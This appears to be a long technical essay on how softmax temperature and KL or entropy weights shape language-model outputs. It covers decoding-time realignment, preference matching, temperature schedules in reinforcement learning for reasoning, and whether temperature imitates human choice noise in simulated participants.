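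A lower T helped in the summarisation tests of Rafailov and colleagues. Human judges compared summaries that one PPO-trained model wrote at T = 0 and T = 1, and they preferred the T = 1 summary in only 17% of comparisons. The weights, the rewards and λ were the same, so the difference came from sampling alone.

In the other comparisons, GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against human-written ones. At T = 0, which was PPO's best temperature, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's held up better. Both methods aim for a policy of the same form, but how a trained model responds to T also depends on the λ each method uses and how close training gets to its target.

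### Changing λ without retraining

Engineers can get the effect of a different λ without retraining if they still have the reference model. The method comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Write π_λ for the best policy at KL weight λ. They prove that the best policy at any other weight is a mixture of π_λ and the reference model:

$$\pi_{\lambda/m}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-m}\;\pi_{\lambda}(y)^{m}$$

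The mixing factor m (λ in the paper) is 0 for the reference model and 1 for the trained model. Values above 1 correspond to a lower KL weight than the one used in training. The proof is that dividing π_λ by π_ref leaves exp(r/λ), up to a constant, and raising that to the power m replaces the KL weight λ with λ/m.

To generate text, the program runs both models at every step and applies the softmax to a combination of their logits:

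$$m\, z_{\text{trained}} + (1-m)\, z_{\text{ref}}$$

In the two-answer example, setting m = 2 doubles the trained model's log-odds of −0.39 and subtracts the reference model's log-odds of −1.39. This gives log-odds of 0.61, or a probability of 0.649, the same as retraining at λ = 1. Sampling at T = 0.5 also doubles the trained model's log-odds but doesn't subtract the reference model's.

The mixture is exact for complete answers but only approximate when applied one token at a time, because the trained logits contain action values for the old λ, and these values change with λ. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to start with token X or token Y, and that X always leads to a reward of 1, while Y is equally likely to lead to a reward of 0 or 3. The value of Y is 2.02 at λ = 2 and 2.36 at λ = 1, because a model trained at the lower λ would reach the reward of 3 more often. Mixing with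 m = 2 still uses the old value, so it starts with Y 73% of the time, compared with 80% after retraining at λ = 1.

The approximation worked well. Liu and colleagues first trained a small model to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. Mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar length. They then trained a larger model to summarise Reddit posts at λ = 0.1 and used mixing to imitate weights from 0.2 down to 0.01. On 1,000 test posts, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge, the mixed models' win rates were close to those of models retrained at each weight. Both sets of results suggested that the original λ was too high.

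A lower λ isn't always better, because the reward only approximates what people want. In the length experiment, a model could earn the full reward by copying the source text and stopping at 45 tokens, and summary quality fell as the length reward rose. Liu and colleagues found the same problem when they asked a model to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding any claims. With m near 0, the model made up extra arguments, and at m = 2 it kept to the list. At m = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

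They also tried the method on Zephyr-7b, a chat model whose developers had published both the reference and trained versions. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the model gave instructions at m = 0 and warned against it at m = 1. At m = 10 it still refused, but its sentences began to lose coherence.

Running two models doubles the time and memory that decoding needs. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find a promising λ and then retraining once at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the mixed probabilities. Both options require the reference model's logits, so someone who can change only T can't use either.

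### Matching the proportions of human preference

RLHF normally treats disagreement among annotators as a nuisance, but Xiao and colleagues want the trained model to reproduce it. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other, the model should give the two answers in those proportions. They call this preference matching. Their example is a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know what share of its customers prefers each dish, which it couldn't learn from a model that always gives the majority's choice.

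Maximising the reward alone gives the majority's answer every time, even if the split is 51 to 49. Adding a KL penalty usually doesn't reproduce the annotators' proportions either. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and λ = 0.1, an answer preferred by 70% of annotators gets 99.98% of the output. At λ = 1 the proportions would match for such a reference model, but Xiao and colleagues found that for most pairs of answers, the reference model's relative probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, since each extra token lowers an answer's probability. If the reference model gives an answer a relative probability of 0.1%, and 88% of annotators prefer that answer, training at λ = 1 raises its probability to only 0.7%.

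They then look for a bonus R, depending only on the probability of an answer, that would produce the right proportions. With π_i for the probability of answer i and r_i for its reward, the policy that maximises the average of r_i + R(π_i) satisfies

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

If the policy matches the annotators under the Bradley–Terry model, r_i equals ln π_i plus a constant. The second and third terms are the derivative of π_i R(π_i), which must therefore equal −ln π_i plus a constant. Integrating gives

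$$R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants don't affect the best policy, and the average of −ln π is the entropy. Preference matching is therefore maximum-entropy control with an entropy weight α of 1. The weight is 1 because the rewards are in units of the annotators' noise. If the rewards were in a fixed unit and the annotators had precision β, the weight would have to be 1/β. Xiao and colleagues set the entropy weight to match the noise so that the model's answers vary as much as the annotators' choices do.

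This match depends on the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula. Xiao and colleagues also offer a version for other choice curves, but one step in its proof is valid only for the exponential. People who choose in proportion to the rewards themselves are a counterexample. Raising every reward by the same amount changes their choices but not the policy that maximises reward plus a bonus, so no bonus of this kind could reproduce their behaviour.

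The plain entropy bonus also fails on text. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models they trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. If one token in an answer can be anything without affecting the reward, there are 50,272 times as many such answers, which has the same effect as an extra reward of ln 50,272, or about 10.8. That is more than the reward gap of 9.2 that corresponds to a 99.99% preference, so many poor answers can together outweigh a much better one, like the ten dull dishes in the canteen.

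With the entropy bonus, OPT-1.3B learned to write nonsense. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable each token of its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 with the penalty, though some of its answers were still unnatural.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy bonus only for answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and apply a KL penalty to the rest. They tested this version by generating two answers to a prompt with each model and comparing the model's relative probabilities for the answers with the reward model's preference between them. With the new method in place of the ordinary penalty, the average KL divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

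These are clear improvements, but the match is still poor. A model would also score 1.57 if it were always certain of an answer that the reward model preferred only 21% of the time. The test compares the language model with the reward model rather than with people, so it would miss any errors in the reward model. The average length of Llama-2-7B's answers rose from 108 to 254 tokens, so the two methods differed in more than their proportions.

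There are also objections to the goal. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to identify the misconception as common, but it shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this and intend their method only for prompts with no single correct answer.

Even on matters of taste, a 70% preference may mean that people consistently disagree with each other or that each person's choice varies, as with the commuters' pooled choices. Some of that variation may come from carelessness, and a model that matches the proportions will copy the careless choices too.

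Near-duplicates also distort the proportions. Preference matching has the same paraphrase problem that Pitis describes for the softmax in general, so an opinion that can be phrased in many ways gets too large a share of the output. The problem is more serious here because the purpose of preference matching is to get the proportions right.

### Sampling temperature during training

Engineers train reasoning models largely on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. The reward doesn't depend on annotators, so there is no human precision to estimate. But the model learns from its own attempts at each problem, and the engineers still have to choose the temperature for sampling those attempts.

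This temperature is easy to confuse with an entropy bonus because both make the model's attempts more varied during training, but only the bonus changes the goal. If training maximises the reward alone, the best policy always gives the correct answer, whatever the temperature of the attempts, whereas with an entropy bonus it sometimes gives a wrong one.

Attempts sampled at a raised temperature no longer come from the policy that the engineers want to improve, which creates a statistical problem. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with importance weights. A token's weight is its probability under the policy divided by its probability at the temperature used. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At T = 1.2 these become 0.862 and 0.138, so the rarer token gets a weight of 0.72 and the more common one 1.04. Without the weights, training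 would count the rarer token too often. Very large weights can make training unstable, so Yang and colleagues cap them.

Other programs treat the tempered policy as the one to improve. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates each token's probability at the temperature used to sample it. A model can cancel out a constant temperature by scaling its logits, so the temperature affects how learning proceeds but doesn't restrict what the model can learn. It also affects later use, because a model trained this way at T = 0.6 and then run at T = 1 samples at 1.67 times its training temperature.

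Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the temperature on two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They trained the models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rates each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same problem. Each reported score is the average percentage of correct answers over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Temperature of the training attempts | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
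|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 13.19 | 22.38 |
| 0.6 | 27.72 | 37.63 |
| 1.0 | 28.88 | 38.50 |
| 1.2 | 29.36 | 39.60 |
| Falls from 1.2 to 0.1 within each attempt | 29.41 | 39.66 |
| The model learns to choose it | 30.47 | 40.91 |

For both models, a higher constant temperature gave a better score. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.2 added less than two points, while reinforcement learning at any of these temperatures added about 15. The last row shows Zhou and colleagues' method, in which a small added network sets the temperature before each token and learns from the same reward. The network set high temperatures where the reasoning was uncertain and low ones for arithmetic, recalling facts and stating the final answer.

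The falling temperature in the fifth row comes from Yang and colleagues. They argue that the first tokens of an attempt determine its general approach, so variety is most useful there, while later randomness mostly introduces mistakes. Their schedule lowers the temperature within a few dozen tokens at the start of training, and over more tokens as training goes on. In their experiments on Qwen and Llama models, it beat constant temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The advantage shrank when the model wrote more attempts per problem during training. For their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, they kept the temperature from falling below 0.8, because very low temperatures led the model to write plausible but wrong solutions.

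The temperature used to sample attempts can also change how random the trained model becomes, even without a reward for entropy. With a constant temperature, the entropy of the model's token choices fell sharply during training, which made it less able to find new solutions. With the falling schedule, entropy sometimes rose again in the middle of training.

An entropy bonus is a more direct way to prevent this collapse, but its weight is hard to set for long answers. Summed over a 1,000-token answer with an average entropy of one nat per token, a weight of 0.01 gives a total bonus of 10, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes work that adjusts the weight during training to keep entropy near a target, much as soft actor-critic does for robots. Other work focuses on the tokens where the model plans its next step, because entropy is higher there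 than in routine calculation. The survey reports strong results both with and without an entropy bonus, and concludes that the bonus's usefulness depends heavily on the setting.

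## Sampling temperature as a stand-in for human variability

Researchers in psychology, economics and marketing use language models as simulated people. They give a model the instructions that a human participant would get, then repeat the request many times to imitate a group. The answers usually vary more at a higher decoding temperature, so it is tempting to treat T as the noise in a person's choices, and a low T as a sign of a more rational person. The argument has three steps:

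1. A person picks option i with probability proportional to exp(βv_i), where v_i is the option's value to that person.
2. A language model picks token i with probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where z_i is the token's logit.
3. T therefore plays the part of 1/β.

The third step needs a further assumption, which is that the logits grow in proportion to value:

$$z_i = k\,v_i + c$$

The constant c cancels in the softmax, so the model chooses with a precision of k/T. To imitate a person with a precision of β, an experimenter would set T to k/β, which requires knowing k. For example, if a model's log-odds rise by 20 for each unit of value, the experimenter would need a temperature of 4 to imitate a person with β = 5.

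The factor k must also be the same for every question. Suppose two questions each have one option worth 1 more than the other, so a person with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time. If the model's log-odds for the better option are 0.5 on the first question and 10 on the second, it matches the person at T = 0.5 on the first and T = 10 on the second, so no single temperature works for both.

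Economists call Boltzmann choice "quantal response", especially in games where players allow for each other's errors. They often write its precision, β here, as λ. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates of λ from 4 to 16 for people, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For choices worth about half a cent, the same range becomes 800 to 3,200 per dollar. T has no units, so T = 1 can't correspond to any of these numbers until someone has measured k.

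*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits a precision parameter to language models' moves in games, all sampled at T = 1. It treats the result as valid only at that temperature, because the fit mixes the model's preferences with the effect of the sampler. Separating the two would require the logits.

### A task where the logits seem to follow value

The best evidence for the analogy comes from *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026), which used a classic task with two boxes that hold red and blue balls in different proportions. Someone picks a box with a known probability and draws a ball, and the model has to say which box the ball came from. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each box. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the expected payoff of naming a box rises linearly with that probability.

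Huang and colleagues made 400 versions of the task and gave each one to GPT-4o-mini 20 times at each of three temperatures. They fitted a logistic curve to how often the model named a box. The fitted precision was effectively infinite at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1.

The curve's good fit is evidence for the analogy, because it means the model named a box more often when that box was more probable. The fall in precision is weaker evidence, because dividing logits by a larger number makes the choices more random whatever the logits measure.

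The precision also falls less with temperature than it would if it were k/T with a fixed k. Halving T from 1 to 0.5 would then double the precision to 17.86, but it rose by a factor of only 1.48. A k that varies between versions of the task could explain this. Suppose two versions have the same correct probability, but the model's log-odds are 4 in one and 0.5 in the other. The pooled answers have log-odds of 1.40 at T = 1 and 1.86 at T = 0.5, a ratio of 1.33, even though the model always picks the better box at T = 0.

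Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that logits are proportional to payoffs. They tested one model on one kind of problem with a calculable answer and did not compare the model's errors with people's.

They were mainly interested in combining answers. A single answer was slightly better at T = 0, but the majority answer among three or five was better at higher temperatures, both with the boxes and on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They explain this with the example of an adviser whose information makes buying a share look either slightly bad (an expected payoff of −0.2) or very bad (−1). A perfectly rational adviser says "sell" in both cases. An adviser with a precision of 2.5 says "buy" 27% of the time in the first case and less than 1% in the second, so an occasional "buy" shows that the case for selling is weak. This use of temperature works whether or not the noise resembles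 a person's.

### The same temperature gives very different amounts of variety

In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked 108 people to rate someone's ability on a five-point scale after reading a sentence containing "even" or "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake", for instance, suggests that Mike isn't much of a cook. They gave the same 60 sentences to Llama 3.3 70B, 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale, at T = 1.

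The people gave "only" sentences an average rating of 4.31, while the model gave them a 5 in all 2,400 answers. On a subset of the sentences, its answers stayed highly stable from T = 0 to T = 2. The softmax formula shows how this can happen. If a model gives one rating a probability of 99.99% and another the remaining 0.01%, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the first only to 99%.

Other models' answers are much less predictable. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) compared three models with people on word association, where a participant sees a cue such as "beach" and says the first word that comes to mind. They used 490 cues, with about 100 people and 100 runs of each model per cue. People gave an average of 38.4 different answers to a cue. They also scored an answer's typicality as how many standard deviations more popular it was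 among people than the average human answer to the cue. People's answers scored 1.67.

| Model | Different answers, T = 1 | Different answers, T = 2 | Typicality, T = 1 | Typicality, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

At T = 2, Mistral comes close to the human level of variety, but it uses words that people rarely say. Qwen hardly varies. At T = 1, it answered "sand" to "beach" every time. Among people, 47% also said "sand", and the other people gave 29 different answers. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person. A higher temperature would make Mistral and Llama as varied as people, but it would also make their answers even less typical.

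The effect of T is harder to predict when answers are longer. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from three commercial models, each run at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. It measured the jumps in meaning from one animal to the next, how predictable the sizes of those jumps were, and how widely the whole list ranged. Some settings matched people on one measure, but none matched on all three. The match did not improve steadily as T rose or fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro had human-like jumps at T = 0, 0.15, 0.6, 0.75 and 1, but not at 0.3, 0.45 or 0.9. The prompts gave the model 30 different occupations to play, so its lists could vary without any randomness in the sampler, which makes the matches at T = 0 less surprising.

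Social simulations that use language models often show less variety than people do. The review *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) includes nine papers that measured variance, and only two of them found it comparable to people's. The other seven included experiments at T = 0, at T = 1 and across a range from 0 to 1.2.

### Models asked to be random

A simulated person sometimes has to choose at random on purpose, as in a game where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for random draws from simple distributions, such as the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability. The draws failed statistical tests at every temperature from 0 to 2, and changing top-p or top-k didn't help. Draws at temperatures up to 10 also failed, and at those settings the models often broke the required answer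 format.

The logits show why. When Qwen3-8B had to name a digit without reasoning first, it gave one digit a probability of 66% and several others less than 0.01% each, so the odds between the first digit and any of those others were more than 6,600 to 1. At a temperature of 2, odds of 6,600 to 1 become 81 to 1, and at a temperature of 10 they are still 2.4 to 1. The same temperature also flattens the distribution for every other token, including those that make the answer readable. In the base model, which had only the initial training on text, no digit had a probability above 14%, so later training probably made the choice much more lopsided.

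Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested models on asymmetric matching pennies. The Row player chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match the Column player, who chooses Left or Right and wants to mismatch. Foster varied Row's prize for Top and Left from two to eight times a base amount. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Row plays Top half the time whatever that prize is, and only Column's behaviour changes. But in an earlier experiment with people, 96% of Row players chose Top when the prize was largest.

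Six models that reasoned before answering chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time with that prize. This looks like a human-like response to value, but other results count against treating T as the players' noise. Foster varied T for three open-weight models that answered immediately, and recorded how often each model's replies to the same prompt departed from its usual choice:

| Model | T = 0.25 | T = 1 |
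|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.3% | 28.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.4% | 36.1% |

At T = 1, Nemotron departs from its usual choice eight times as often as Gemma does, so temperature alone is a poor predictor of how noisy a simulated player will be.

The logits also depend on features of the prompt that have no value to the player. In the version with the smallest prize, swapping the two actions leaves the game unchanged, so a Boltzmann chooser with no particular expectation about the opponent would pick each action half the time at any β. With a base prize of $100, Gemma almost always picked the action listed first in the prompt, in both the matching and mismatching roles. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

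Multiplying all the prizes by ten tests proportionality directly. If β per dollar is fixed and expectations about the opponent don't change, someone who picks the better action 60% of the time would then pick it 98% of the time. In Foster's experiment, no model's average share moved by more than 4.4 points. But he notes that prize size has little systematic effect on people in similar games either, which also casts doubt on the first step of the argument, at least if β is meant to be constant per dollar.

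In a separate task, Foster told the models what probabilities to use, such as 1/3 for J. Raising T from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen's average error from 17.6 to 9.1 points, but no setting brought any model to the stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. When the six models could reason and request a random number from a tool, their average errors fell from 15–19 points to 1–3. They could follow a rule for turning a random number into a choice, but their token sampling didn't produce choices at the stated probabilities.

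### When a higher temperature narrows the gap

Raising T sometimes makes simulated answers more like people's. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used language models to rerun nine operations-management experiments, in which participants decide, for example, how much stock to order or how much to bid. The models often reproduced the direction of the human results, but their answers bunched around a few values. For Llama-70B, this lack of spread accounted for more than 70% of the gap between simulated and human answers in four of the nine experiments.

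They measured the gap by Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They tried 144 combinations of temperature and sampling rules on Qwen-32B, with temperatures from 0.5 to 4. Higher temperatures generally reduced the distance. Tuning cut it by 12% to 76% compared with the default settings, depending on the experiment.

Despite these gains, the model often failed to give a usable answer above T = 1.5, and the comparison leaves out simulated participants who failed three times in a row. The best temperature also varied. Qwen-32B did as well as a larger model at T = 3 in one experiment but needed T = 3.5 or 4 in another. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in simulated surveys, where a higher temperature increased variance but produced fewer valid answers. To find the right temperature, an experimenter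 needs human data from the same task, which the simulation was meant to replace.

A smaller distance also doesn't mean the noise is the right kind. Suppose half of all managers order 5 units and half order 15. A model that always orders 10 is 5 units away on average. If a higher temperature spreads its orders evenly between 5 and 15, the distance falls to 2.5, but nothing in the model corresponds to the two groups.

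### Many draws from one model and many people

The variance of answers in a group has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid i)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_i\left(\mathbb{E}[X \mid i]\right)$$

The first part is how much each person i varies from one occasion to the next, and the second is how much people differ from each other. Repeated draws from one model with one prompt have only the first part. Brousse and Radpour describe these draws as noise around a single fixed judgement and contrast them with people, who differ in how they interpret a sentence. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same distinction and attributes people's disagreement about the emotion in a text to differences in perception, culture and context.

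When each person answers once, differences between people and randomness within each person can produce the same data, as in the commuters' pooled choices. A second answer from each person distinguishes the two. People who always choose the same drink will repeat their answer, while two draws from a model that picks tea with probability 0.7 and coffee otherwise will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

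Differences between people also make their answers to different questions correlated. Suppose half of a population would answer yes to two questions about trust and half would answer no to both. A model that outputs yes to each question half the time, in separate conversations, produces each of the four combinations of answers a quarter of the time. Changing T can alter the proportion of yes answers to each question, but the two answers remain independent because they are sampled separately.

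One remedy is to give the model information about a different person each time. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) showed three models how real people from a panel of 2,058 had answered one questionnaire, and had the models answer another questionnaire as each person. It then compared the correlations between questionnaires with those in the human data. For all three models, the correlations moved further from the human ones as T rose above the model's default, so extra randomness in each answer did not substitute for differences between people.

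The description of the person can matter much more than T. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of design choices, simulated preferences differed significantly from real ones on 41% of tasks at T = 0.2. Lowering the temperature had made no significant difference, but changing how the prompts presented the personas raised that share to 91%. The original prompts had given unpopular options too much weight, which made the simulated preferences too varied, and a lower temperature didn't correct this.

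### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, the temperature acts on every token of the reasoning as well as on the choice. Write g for the text that comes before the choice, Q_T(g) for its probability at temperature T, and q_T(A | g) for the probability of choosing A after it. Then

$$P_T(A) = \sum_g Q_T(g)\, q_T(A \mid g)$$

As with any text of several tokens, this generally differs from tempering the overall probability of A. Suppose a simulated shopper chooses between two kettles, A and B. Its reasoning starts with price 40% of the time, quality 30% and looks 30%. Starting with price always leads to B, and starting with either of the others always leads to A. The table compares this shopper with one that has the same preferences at T = 1 but answers immediately.

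| T | Chooses A, answering at once | Chooses A, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 39% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering T makes the first shopper more reliable, as raising β would. Most of the second shopper's reasoning favours A, but that reasoning is most likely to start with price, so lowering T reverses the shopper's preference.

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, call the first token that settles the choice the pivot token. Its probabilities depend on the text before it, which differs from run to run and may already make one choice almost certain. In Foster's game, with T = 1 and the largest prize, two replies from Qwen3.8 as the Row player agreed 60% of the time when it answered immediately and 99% of the time when it reasoned first. In all 12 of the reasoned replies that Foster read from the games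 with larger prizes, the model worked out the correct equilibrium probabilities, then gave reasons for picking one action.

Researchers who use commercial models often can't examine this process, because the providers in Foster's experiment return only summaries of the reasoning, and some no longer let users set T. When token probabilities are available, Sun and Zhang recommend averaging the probabilities at the pivot token over several runs at T = 1, with no limits on which tokens the sampler can pick. In a simulated study of how shoppers respond to prices, this gave accurate estimates with about a twentieth of the computation needed to count choices. The method measures the model's own distribution of choices better, but researchers would still need human data to find out whether people choose the same way.

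## Does softmax choice show that an agent values randomness?

Suppose a person picks option A, worth 1 to her, over option B, worth 0, 73.1% of the time. Her choices follow a softmax with β = 1. The same probabilities maximise her average reward plus α times entropy when α = 1. This match does not show that she values randomness at one unit of reward per nat, or that an assistant acting for her should value it too. An assistant that did would pick B for her 26.9% of the time.

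The conclusion doesn't follow, because her choices would look the same if her tastes changed from day to day, if she made mistakes, or if finding the better option took effort. In all three cases, an assistant that always picked A would serve her better than one that randomised.

### One formula, several objectives

The premise that people choose by a softmax is only roughly true. Skalse and Abate point to observable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models. But the argument would fail even if the softmax fitted human choices perfectly.

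A softmax does maximise reward plus weighted entropy, but so many objectives have the same maximum that this says little about what the chooser wants. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) study choosers who maximise

$$\sum_i p_i v_i - \sum_i c(p_i)$$

where v_i is the value of option i and c is a cost that depends on the probability of choosing it. If c(p) = α p ln p, subtracting the cost is the same as adding α times the entropy. A person who dislikes the effort of being precise and a person who enjoys being random could therefore maximise the same expression. Physics has a similar case. A gas at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution that minimises average energy minus temperature times entropy, and nobody concludes that the gas wants disorder.

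The argument also has an odd consequence. If rushing someone halves her choice precision, it would double the value she places on randomness.

### Randomness as saved effort

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, trace choice noise and the entropy term to a single source, the cost of making an uncertain outcome certain. They require this cost to depend only on the outcome's probability p, to add up across successive outcomes, and to be higher for less probable outcomes. Only −(1/β) ln p meets these conditions. In their physical example, pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −ln p.

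A person starts with default probabilities p₀, perhaps from habit, and moves to the probabilities p that maximise

$$\sum_i p_i v_i - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

As in training with a KL penalty, the solution is p_i ∝ p₀,i exp(βv_i). If every option on a fixed menu has the same default probability p₀,i, the person chooses exactly as if she received an entropy bonus with α = 1/β.

This is a strong case for treating the two temperatures as one quantity, but that quantity sets how heavily precision is penalized. With equal defaults and β = 1, moving to A's probability of 73.1% carries a penalty of 0.111, which leaves 0.620 of the average reward of 0.731. Choosing A with certainty would raise the penalty to 0.693 and leave only 0.307. The person accepts some randomness because the penalty for removing it is too large, and she would prefer to get A every time if she didn't have to do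 the work of choosing precisely.

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, interpret the entropy term the same way. They assume that people make mistakes, and use the reduction in entropy as the penalty for making fewer mistakes.

Consciously solving this problem would be harder than finding the best option. Ortega and Braun avoid this paradox by supposing that the person doesn't reason about her limits. She searches at random until her time or energy runs out, then takes the best option she has found. This is like drawing numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back, and keeping the highest number seen. If the numbers from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the chance of seeing a 10 is 10% after one draw and 65% after ten. Her choices look random to an observer, even though she is always trying to find a better option.

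In this picture β corresponds to the number of draws. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the urn's distribution and a suitable softmax shrinks exponentially as the draws increase. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both distributions end up with nearly all their probability on the best option, so they would converge anyway.

### Randomness from missing information

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, put the cost one step earlier, in learning what the options are worth. Their person can study the options before choosing, in any way she likes, but pays a price κ for each nat of information (they write it as λ). The price is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask. Her best strategy gives

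$$P(i \mid v) = \frac{P_i\, e^{v_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j P_j\, e^{v_j/\kappa}}$$

where P_i is her overall probability of choosing option i before she learns anything. If the options look alike beforehand, these overall probabilities are equal and the formula is the ordinary softmax with β = 1/κ.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two unmarked boxes. At κ = 1, the person learns 0.111 nats and picks the right box 73.1% of the time, which leaves 0.620 after subtracting κ times the information learned, the same numbers as before. But if someone tells her which box holds the prize, she picks it every time, however high κ is. A person who valued randomness would still pick the wrong box 26.9% of the time.

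In Matějka and McKay's main example, a commuter knows how long the train takes but doesn't know whether the buses are fast or slow. If the train is at least as good as a fast bus, she always takes the train and never checks the bus timetable. If she knows that the red and blue buses are equally fast, she can ignore one of them, so adding the second bus doesn't make her less likely to take the train. The model produces softmax choice when options look alike beforehand, but avoids the usual red bus problem.

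### Entropy as a measure of the observer's ignorance

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning comes closest to treating people as if they value entropy. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method models the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour it learns from, as maximising reward plus an entropy bonus. The original argument for the method doesn't include the claim that people value entropy.

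Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, consider an observer who knows the averages of some features of a person's behaviour, such as how far she drives on motorways. Many policies would produce the same averages, so the observer picks the one with the most causal entropy, which measures how uncertain each action is given only what the person could have known at the time. The Lagrange multipliers that enforce the averages become the reward weights, and the resulting policy satisfies the soft Bellman equation.

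They justify this choice as a cautious prediction. Among predictions that use only the known averages, it has the smallest worst-case log-loss. Log-loss is the average of minus the log of the probability that the observer gave to what the person actually did. For example, suppose a walker has three routes, of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres, and the observer knows only that she walks 2 kilometres on average. The maximum-entropy prediction gives each route a probability of one third, so its log-loss is ln 3, or 1.10, whatever she does. A prediction that she alternates between the shortest and longest routes would have an infinite log-loss if she always took the middle one.

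If a walker always takes the middle route, the walker's choices have zero entropy, but the observer's prediction has the highest possible entropy. That entropy measures the observer's uncertainty about the walker's choice, as it does in the satisficing derivation by Jeon and colleagues.

The method has a good record of predicting people's behavior. In *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) applied it to more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving and to weeks of recorded pedestrian movement. Accurate predictions support using the formula, but they can't show that a taxi driver wants to be unpredictable.

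In an experiment with a simulated helicopter, Ziebart and colleagues used entropy to interpret noisy behaviour but not to decide how to fly. They made five flawed demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to a good controller, and used maximum causal entropy to learn a cost function from them. They then found the controller that was optimal for that cost function, with no entropy bonus. For this kind of problem, such a controller is always at least as good as the demonstrations under the true costs, and it was often better.

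### Axioms that put a price on choosing

Pitis asks what an agent should value rather than what people do value. His axioms lead to an entropy bonus without assuming one.

The claim that a softmax agent values randomness is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized. The theory's independence axiom implies that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. If an agent's own random choice counts as a lottery, then choosing A, worth 1, with probability 0.731 and B, worth 0, otherwise is worth 0.731. The soft value of the same choice is 1.313. The difference of 0.582 is the entropy, which the axiom does not allow to add value. Without the entropy term, though, adding B to a menu that contained only A lowers the menu's value from 1 to 0.731, so the agent is worse off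 for having more options.

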